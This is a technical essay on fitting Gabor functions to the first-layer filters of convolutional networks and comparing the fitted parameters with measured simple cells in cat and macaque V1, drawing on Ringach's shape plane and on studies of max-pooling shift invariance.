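The second layer of InceptionV1 is a 1 × 1 convolution, so each of its units has a single weight for each of the 64 first-layer filters. Plotting a unit's weights against the filters' fitted θ and phase shows which orientations and phases it combines. One family of units, the complex Gabors, has positive weights from several filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign. These units respond to stripes or edges of one orientation, largely regardless of exact position or which side is dark, as complex cells do in the visual cortex.

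This works because, as the last row of the phase table shows, the summed response of four equally weighted phases 90° apart never falls below 71% of its maximum as the grating moves. A unit with weights only from filters of one sign would not respond at some grating positions. A 1 × 1 unit receives all its inputs from the same image position, so this reading has to compare the filters' phases at the middle of the patch rather than the fitted φ, which also depends on where each filter's envelope is centred.

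### Lateral connections

Bertoni and colleagues used fitted parameters to interpret connections within a layer. They trained their network, froze it, and then added learned lateral connections among the 64 first-layer filters, reaching up to 6 pixels in each direction. The layer's new output was the average of its original output and that output passed through the lateral connections. With these connections, the network classified 79% of its test images correctly, more than it did without them.

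The learned connections form a table of 13 × 13 × 64 × 64 numbers, in which the order of the filters is arbitrary. Bertoni and colleagues used the fitted values to make sense of it:

1. They used φ to separate the even filters from the odd ones.
2. They used x0 and y0 to shift each set of connections, so that a displacement of zero means that the centres of two filters coincide.
3. They sorted the filters by θ.

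For a chosen filter, they then drew an arrow at each displacement, setting its direction by summing the orientations of all the connected filters, weighted by connection strength. Curves that follow the arrows run parallel to the chosen filter near its centre and gradually bend away further out. The pattern resembles the "association field" that Field, Hayes and Hess proposed in 1993 to explain how people group separate short edges into one smooth contour. It also resembles curves that two of Bertoni's co-authors, Citti and Sarti, had derived with Sanguinetti in 2010 from how often edges occur together in photographs. The similarity to those curves suggests that the network learned these connections from the regularities of contours.

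The evidence is still rather limited. Bertoni and colleagues show the field for only one filter, an even filter oriented at 138°. They found the curves very close to circular arcs, but most gentle curves look like arcs over 6 pixels. They also acknowledge that the bending is less evident than in the photograph-based curves. Adding orientations as ordinary arrows can also give misleading results for even filters, because arrows at 1° and 179° nearly cancel even though the bars are almost parallel. Doubling the angles before adding and halving the angle of the sum avoids this. Repeating the analysis with the θ values shuffled among the filters would show how much of the pattern comes from the procedure.

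Errors in the fitted centres probably matter little here. An error of 0.3 pixels can change φ considerably, but it is small compared with connections that span 13 pixels.

### Stride, aliasing and max pooling

Fitted frequencies also predict when a small shift of the image will change a layer's output. AlexNet applies its filters at every fourth pixel. If an image has vertical stripes with a wavelength of 4 pixels and a filter matches them, each step of the filter covers exactly one cycle, so all its responses along a row are the same. When the stripes line up with the filter, every response is at its maximum. Shifting the image by 1 pixel from there makes them all zero, and shifting it by 2 makes them all negative, which the threshold sets to zero. This happens because the samples are too far apart to capture the wave, a problem called aliasing.

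Max pooling can repair some of the damage because it keeps the largest of several neighbouring responses. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, worked out when it succeeds by comparing it with the modulus √(r₁² + r₂²), where r₁ is the filter's response and r₂ that of its quadrature partner. They proved that the modulus changes little under small shifts if the filter passes a narrow enough range of frequencies. For a stride of m pixels, the range may be at most 1/(2m) cycles per pixel wide, which is 0.125 for AlexNet and 0.25 for ResNet. The example filter's range of 0.15 at half height would be too wide for AlexNet's stride.

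Max pooling approximates the modulus if one of the positions it compares lies close to a crest of the wave. It usually compares nine responses in a 3 × 3 grid. From one position to the next, the phase of the wave advances by 360° · m · f cos θ horizontally and 360° · m · f sin θ vertically. If the nine phases are spread around the circle, one of them is always near a crest. If they coincide, pooling doesn't help at all. Leterme and colleagues express the expected squared error, relative to the squared modulus, as

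```
γ² = 3/2 + (1/4π) · Σ [ sin δ − 8 sin(δ/2) ]
```

where each δ is the gap between two neighbouring phases on the circle. For vertical stripes, the formula gives these values:

| Wavelength | Stride 4 (AlexNet) | Stride 2 (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| 8 pixels | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 12 pixels | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 16 pixels | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The error is largest in the case described above, where all nine phases coincide. With a stride of 2, the error grows again at long wavelengths because the nine positions cover too little of a cycle. The error can be much smaller for oblique stripes, because the horizontal and vertical steps then add different amounts of phase. If these amounts are 40° and 120°, the nine phases are evenly spaced and the error is below 0.001. The formula leaves out a second source of error, which grows with the filter's bandwidth and the size of the pooling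 grid. It also assumes that f is large compared with the bandwidth, which isn't true of many learned filters.

Leterme and colleagues checked the theory on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in greyscale, with 32 fixed wavelet filters for a stride of 2 and 128 for a stride of 4. Max pooling differed most from the modulus near the predicted frequencies, where its output also tended to change more when they shifted the image by one pixel. Filters with horizontal stripes were stable under horizontal shifts, as expected, and the modulus was nearly stable at every frequency. The experiment confirms the theory for well-behaved filters that resemble those of trained networks but are not learned. It does not show how much of the shift sensitivity in AlexNet or ResNet the theory explains. Measuring the same quantities for learned filters and plotting them against the fitted f and θ would show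 this.

A follow-up, *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022), replaces max pooling with the modulus for Gabor-like filters. It is impossible to predict before training which filters will become Gabor-like, so the method fixes a set number of channels as wavelets and trains the rest without this constraint. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2024) present the replacement as a way to improve both accuracy and stability.

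### Bias, gain and later use

The eight parameters describe the weights w, but the unit's output also depends on the constant b. Suppose b is negative and half as large as the filter's response to its best grating at full contrast. The example filter's tuning width then shrinks from 70° to about 45°, because the threshold cuts off the lower half of the curve. At half the contrast, the unit doesn't respond at all. Two filters with identical fits can therefore have different tuning curves, and a single filter's curve can change with contrast.

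The amplitude A does not measure a filter's importance either. If a filter's weights and its bias b are halved, and every later weight that applies to its output is doubled, the network's output stays exactly the same. Comparing amplitudes within a layer therefore makes sense only if the comparison includes those later weights.

The second-layer weights show only how strongly the next layer is connected to a filter. A second-layer unit with large weights may itself have little effect on the network's predictions. Removing the filter and counting the changed predictions is more direct, but few may change if the layer has near-duplicates of the filter. The fitted parameters identify these near-duplicates, so that the whole group can be removed together.

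## Comparing fitted filters with measured simple cells

Comparing a first layer with V1 means comparing two sets of fitted Gabor parameters. The neurons' parameters come from noisy recordings and depend on how the experimenters mapped the receptive fields and which cells they kept.

### How well the function fits real cells

Jones and Palmer (1987) tested Daugman's two-dimensional Gabor function on simple cells in the cat. They mapped each cell's receptive profile with small spots of light and fitted the function to it by least squares. The residuals had no spatial structure and statistically looked like random error.

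They also fitted the function to an independent set of measurements. In *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) had recorded the responses of 36 simple cells to drifting gratings, presented in random order from a 16 × 16 grid of spatial frequencies and orientations. Most parameters estimated from the gratings agreed closely with those estimated from the spots. This is good evidence that the cells are roughly linear, because a strongly nonlinear cell would seem to have different filters when tested with spots and with gratings.

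A noisy receptive-field map can hide a small systematic misfit, so a residual that looks like random error is weaker evidence of a good fit than it may seem. A network's weights contain no measurement noise, so whatever a fit leaves over is part of the filter. A neuron and a filter with exactly the same shape could therefore get different results from this test.

*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Ringach, 2002) provides the standard data for monkeys. Ringach showed anaesthetised macaques a rapid sequence of gratings with random orientations, frequencies and phases. He weighted each grating by its correlation with a neuron's spikes, then added up the weighted gratings to get the neuron's profile. This method recovers the profile only up to an unknown scale factor, so the amplitude A can't be compared between neurons and filters.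 A profile changes over the tens of milliseconds after a stimulus, so Ringach fitted the eight-parameter function to the profile at its strongest moment. The function described the profiles reasonably well. Letting the envelope and the stripes have different angles helped for only a few cells.

Ringach made 107 measurements and kept 70, discarding the rest mainly because the eyes might have moved. This strictness was necessary because a typical cell near the centre of gaze prefers about 4 cycles per degree, so an eye drift of one thirtieth of a degree shifts the measured phase by 48°. Ringach also left out complex cells and cells whose phase drifted by more than 20° during the central 15 milliseconds of the response. Most of the cells with drifting phase were selective for the direction of motion.

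Newer methods exclude cells for other reasons. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024) trained a small convolutional model to predict the responses of each neuron in two visual areas of the cat, then fitted Gabor functions to the learned filters. It kept only neurons whose model explained more than 10% of the variance in responses to new images (94 of 104 in one area and 57 of 64 in the other). For one neuron it shows, the Gabor function fitted the filter very well but the model explained only 15% of the variance, so a close fit to an estimated filter is weak evidence that the filter captures much of the neuron's behaviour.

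### Cells with other shapes

Some V1 cells have receptive fields with no stripes to fit. Ringach found many that were close to round blobs, and these cells were broadly tuned for orientation and responded most to low spatial frequencies. Ringach also cites earlier recordings of broadly tuned cells in all layers of macaque V1.

Double-opponent cells, which compare colours and positions at the same time, form another group. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2021) describes Conway and Livingstone's recordings of these cells in V1 of alert macaques. The cells had roughly circular regions that oppose red to green or yellow to blue, and they resemble some of the colour-contrast filters in trained networks. A comparison limited to good Gabor fits would leave out both these cells and these filters.

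Researchers also dispute whether the Gabor function is the right formula even for striped cells. Stork and Wilson (1990) raised the question in *Do Gabor functions provide appropriate descriptions of visual cortical receptive fields?* The theoretical case for the Gabor function is weak because only its complex version reaches the uncertainty limit, and a cell's profile is real-valued.

For edges, a Gaussian derivative has a smaller product of spreads in space and frequency than a Gabor function. In one dimension, the smallest product possible for an antisymmetric profile is 3/(4π), three times the general limit, and the first derivative of a Gaussian has exactly this value. Among symmetric profiles, a plain Gaussian blob has the smallest product, so the uncertainty principle does not explain why a bar-shaped cell would have flanks.

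One reply is that the formula can describe the cells well even if the theory behind it is wrong, and Jones and Palmer's residuals support this. But a rival function might leave equally random residuals on the same cells. Gaussian derivatives nearly coincide with Gabor functions for edges and bars, so the two are hard to distinguish in noisy maps. The dispute continues. In 2012, Azzopardi and Petkov presented a model built from the inputs to V1 that, according to their paper's title, outperforms the Gabor function. *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells* (2025) builds on Gaussian derivatives, which it says model the "qualitative shape" of simple cells rather well. A qualitative match doesn't show which function fits better. To find out, one would have to fit both to half of each cell's data and compare their errors on the other half.

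### Ringach's plane

Neurons have sizes in degrees of vision and filters have sizes in pixels. Ringach's way of comparing shapes avoids this problem by measuring the envelope in wavelengths:

```
nx = σx · f        ny = σy · f
```

Enlarging a profile multiplies both widths by some factor and divides f by the same factor, so nx and ny stay the same. Moving the profile, rotating it or changing its phase doesn't affect them either. Each cell or filter can be plotted as one point with coordinates nx and ny. nx determines the number of cycles under the envelope (about 4nx) and the frequency bandwidth, while ny determines how narrowly the profile is tuned for orientation.

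| nx | ny | Cycles | Appearance | Orientation width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A round blob, if φ is near 0° | None |
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.4 | A short bar with two flanks | About 76° |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.25 | The AlexNet-sized example used earlier | About 62° |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | A few long stripes | About 21° |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 | A patch of grating with about eight stripes | About 21° |

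The macaque cells lie roughly along a curve that starts near the origin, so cells with more stripes also tend to have longer ones. The median distance from the origin is 0.43. nx and ny would be correlated even if the widths and the frequency were unrelated, because f is a factor in both. If the logarithms of σx, σy and f were independent with equal variance, the logarithms of nx and ny would have a correlation of 0.5. An upward trend alone is therefore weak evidence that fitted filters match the cells, and a match must also reproduce the position and spread of the points.

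The plane is also ambiguous near the origin. When the search fits a Gabor function to the first derivative of a Gaussian, f tends towards zero, and so do both coordinates. A long, sharply oriented edge can therefore appear close to the round blobs, and only the phase distinguishes them. In Ringach's data, most cells near the origin have a phase near 0°, which suggests that they are blobs.

The plane also doesn't help to decide between the Gabor function and the Gaussian derivative. The short bar in the table is the best Gabor fit to the second derivative of a round Gaussian, and its distance from the origin is also 0.43, so a population of cells whose receptive fields were all Gaussian derivatives could have the same median as Ringach's.

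Jones and Palmer's cat cells lie slightly to the left of the macaque cells, so they appear to have fewer stripes. Ringach suspects that mapping the cat cells with spots of light caused this difference. Suppose a neuron has the profile of the AlexNet-sized bar, whose flanks are about a third as strong as its centre, and fires only when its input exceeds 0.4 times the input from a spot on the centre. A dark spot on a flank produces too little input to make the neuron fire, so the map shows a bar without flanks. A large grating covers the centre and flanks together, so the flanks can affect the response. The two methods could therefore put the same neuron at different points in the plane.

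### Do phases cluster?

Ringach folded the phases into the range from 0° to 90° and found two clusters, with even profiles near 0° and odd profiles near 90°. A test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak at about the 2% level. Cells tended to be even near the origin of the plane and odd far from it. All the earlier studies of the cat, including Jones and Palmer's, had reported evenly spread phases. Hubel and Wiesel counted 38 simple cells that had a centre with unequal flanks, which also suggests that intermediate phases are common in cats.

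Ringach checked whether the two phase clusters were an artefact. The confidence intervals for phase had a median size of about 9°, and only a quarter were larger than 16°. Simulated cells with random phases and various thresholds, measured and fitted in the same way, showed no bias towards either cluster.

Several things could explain the disagreement with the cat studies. All but one of those studies ignored cells whose phase drifts over time, and all but Jones and Palmer reduced the profile to one dimension, which makes the phase estimate noisier. Either problem could blur two clusters into an even spread. Unnoticed eye movements could do the same, though cats are less vulnerable to them because their receptive fields are larger. The two species may also differ in how phase is distributed.

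Ringach's selection may also have sharpened the clusters, because it excluded cells whose phase drifts steadily, which can pass through intermediate values. The even cluster consists partly of blobs, which are necessarily symmetric. The excess of odd profiles among well-tuned cells still needs explaining, but that half of the sample had only 35 cells. I would not say that a network's phases match or don't match V1 on this evidence, at least not without naming the species.

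### Learned filters in the same plane

Ringach plotted filters from two theories of V1 alongside measured neurons. In both theories, a photograph is a weighted sum of learned patterns. Independent component analysis, which Saremi and colleagues also used, makes the weights independent, and sparse coding also keeps most of them near zero. Ringach used the filters that compute the weights as the receptive profiles, rather than the learned patterns, because the patterns overlap and the weight of one depends on the others. For sparse coding, these filters came from a simulated mapping experiment.

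Gabor functions fit both sets of filters approximately, but neither set matched the macaque cells. The filters from independent component analysis had more stripes than the cells and varied much less in shape. The sparse-coding filters varied more, but the vast majority also had more stripes than the cells. Neither set contained many blobs. The sparse-coding filters did tend to be odd-symmetric, like the well-tuned macaque cells. Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory, since the filters also depend on the choice of images, their preprocessing and the algorithm.

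Later work supports this caution. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* (2019) simulated mapping the same model cells with white noise that first passed through either a whitening filter or a low-pass filter. The whitening filter produced profiles with more and thinner stripes. Preprocessing can therefore shift points in the direction that Ringach's two theories deviated from the data.

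Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, avoided the fitting step by making the learned patterns Gabor functions from the start. The model learned the widths, orientation, frequency and phase of 256 functions from 16 × 16 patches of whitened photographs. Loxley's lines of best fit between width and wavelength put a typical function at nx ≈ 0.5 and ny between about 0.95 and 1.2, more than twice as far from the origin as the median macaque cell. There were no blobs. (Loxley's σx runs along the stripes, so the two widths have to be swapped before plotting.)

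Loxley reports two agreements with measurements from cats, but both are weaker than they appear. The phases were evenly spread, as in the cat studies, but they were already evenly spread before training, and learning hardly changed them. The functions were also about twice as long as they were wide, within the range Daugman had found in cats, but Loxley had to make the model learn length five times faster than width to get this result. When the two rates were swapped, the functions were about twice as wide as they were long. Ordinary sparse coding provides some independent support for the long shapes, because it kept them when it started from them but changed the wide ones.

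Blobs do appear in other versions of sparse coding. According to Loxley, a model by Rehn and Sommer produced them with a stricter form of sparseness, and one by Olshausen produced centre-surround filters when it had ten times as many patterns as it needed. Lörincz and colleagues used a model with 16 times as many filters as inputs. They separated out the large-scale structure of the images before sparse coding, and found that the filters became more varied in shape, closer to what experiments show. The absence of blobs therefore seems to come from particular versions of sparse coding rather than from the principle itself.

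Xiong and colleagues came closer to the macaque data with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the probability of its input patches. They added a penalty for filters that resemble one another. The learned filters differed only slightly from the macaque cells in Ringach's plane, and their length-to-width ratios had a similar distribution. Both results exclude filters with poor fits. The filters looked much the same when they replaced the penalty with one that favoured sparse activity or one that favoured selective units.

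Singer and colleagues compared their video-predicting network with macaque V1 using responses to gratings instead of fitted shapes. The median orientation bandwidth was 37.5° for the model and 23.5° for the neurons, so the model's units were less sharply tuned. Circular variance is 0 for a unit that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a unit with no preference. It was nearly equal for simple cells, at 0.47 in the model and 0.45 in V1, but differed more for complex cells, at 0.85 and 0.66. The comparison included simple-type units only if a Gabor function fitted them.

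All these models learned without labels. Few plots in Ringach's plane exist for networks trained to classify images, although claims about a likeness to V1 often concern those networks. Goncalves and Welchman's depth network learned from labelled examples, but its fits are one-dimensional and so give no ny. The bandwidth calculation failed for 13 of its 56 filters, which happens when nx is below about 0.19, so roughly a quarter of the filters probably lie towards the left of the plane. AlexNet's weights are public, and plotting all its first-layer filters would take only 96 fits.

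### What a match would show

A match in absolute frequency is almost no evidence that the filters resemble simple cells, because a pixel has no fixed size in degrees of vision. A filter with f = 0.25 responds most strongly to 4 cycles per degree if a 224-pixel image spans 14° of the visual field, and so does a filter with f = 0.125 if the image spans 7°. Choosing a suitable viewing distance can therefore make the average frequencies agree. The range of frequencies in octaves is more informative, since it doesn't depend on viewing distance. The neurons compared should still have receptive fields at similar distances from the centre of gaze, because receptive fields in V1 get larger farther from the centre, whereas a convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere.

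Ringach's plane removes the problem of units, but the size of the filter still restricts where its points can fall. If the envelope has to fit inside the patch from −2σ to +2σ, σ can be at most a quarter of the patch's width:

| Filter size | Largest σ | Largest nx or ny at a wavelength of 4 pixels | At 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 7 × 7 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 11 × 11 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
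| 16 × 16 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A 7 × 7 filter with a wavelength of 4 to 8 pixels will almost always fall in the same region as the macaque cells. This follows from the filter size, which the designers chose before any training. Fitting smoothed noise patches of the same size and plotting them in the same plane would show how much of a match comes from the patch alone. If a 7 × 7 layer has no long filters with many stripes, the reason may also be that they don't fit in the patch.

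Selection makes the filters and simple cells look more alike. Neuroscientists leave out complex cells and unstable recordings, and modellers leave out blobs, filters at the edge of the patch and poor fits. The remaining filters and neurons all resemble Gabor functions because those that didn't were removed. Suppose 40% of a layer's filters and 80% of the simple cells pass the same test. Their points could coincide perfectly in a plot of the fitted parameters even though Gabor-like shapes were twice as common among the simple cells. Any such plot should therefore be accompanied by the share of each population that passed and the shapes of the rest.

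The most serious difficulty is that many training objectives lead to similar filters. Sparse coding, independence, diversity, predicting the next frame and naming objects all produce oriented, striped patterns, so we cannot use these patterns to determine which theory is true of the brain. Small details of training can matter more than the objective. In the first layer of Singer and colleagues' model, lowering the penalty on large weights changed the filters from centre-surround, like those of the retina, to Gabor-like, with the same objective and videos.

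Better evidence comes from properties on which the models disagree, such as the share of blobs, the spread of the points along Ringach's curve and the relation between phase and tuning. *Do the receptive fields in the primary visual cortex span a variability* (2025) examines another, the range of elongation. It uses a model based on Gaussian derivatives, in which longer profiles are more sharply tuned for orientation. From this model and published measurements of orientation tuning, it argues that the measurements are consistent with V1 cells varying in elongation. This counts against models whose filters all have nearly the same proportions, although the paper infers elongation from tuning rather than measuring it directly.

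Recent work on predicting neural activity also distinguishes similarity in shape from similarity in function. In the 2026 experiments of Deng and colleagues on mouse V1, better Gabor fits to the first-layer filters were not associated with better predictions of neural activity. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, also from 2026, reports in its title that untrained networks, whose filters are random and not learned, can be more similar to V1 than trained ones.
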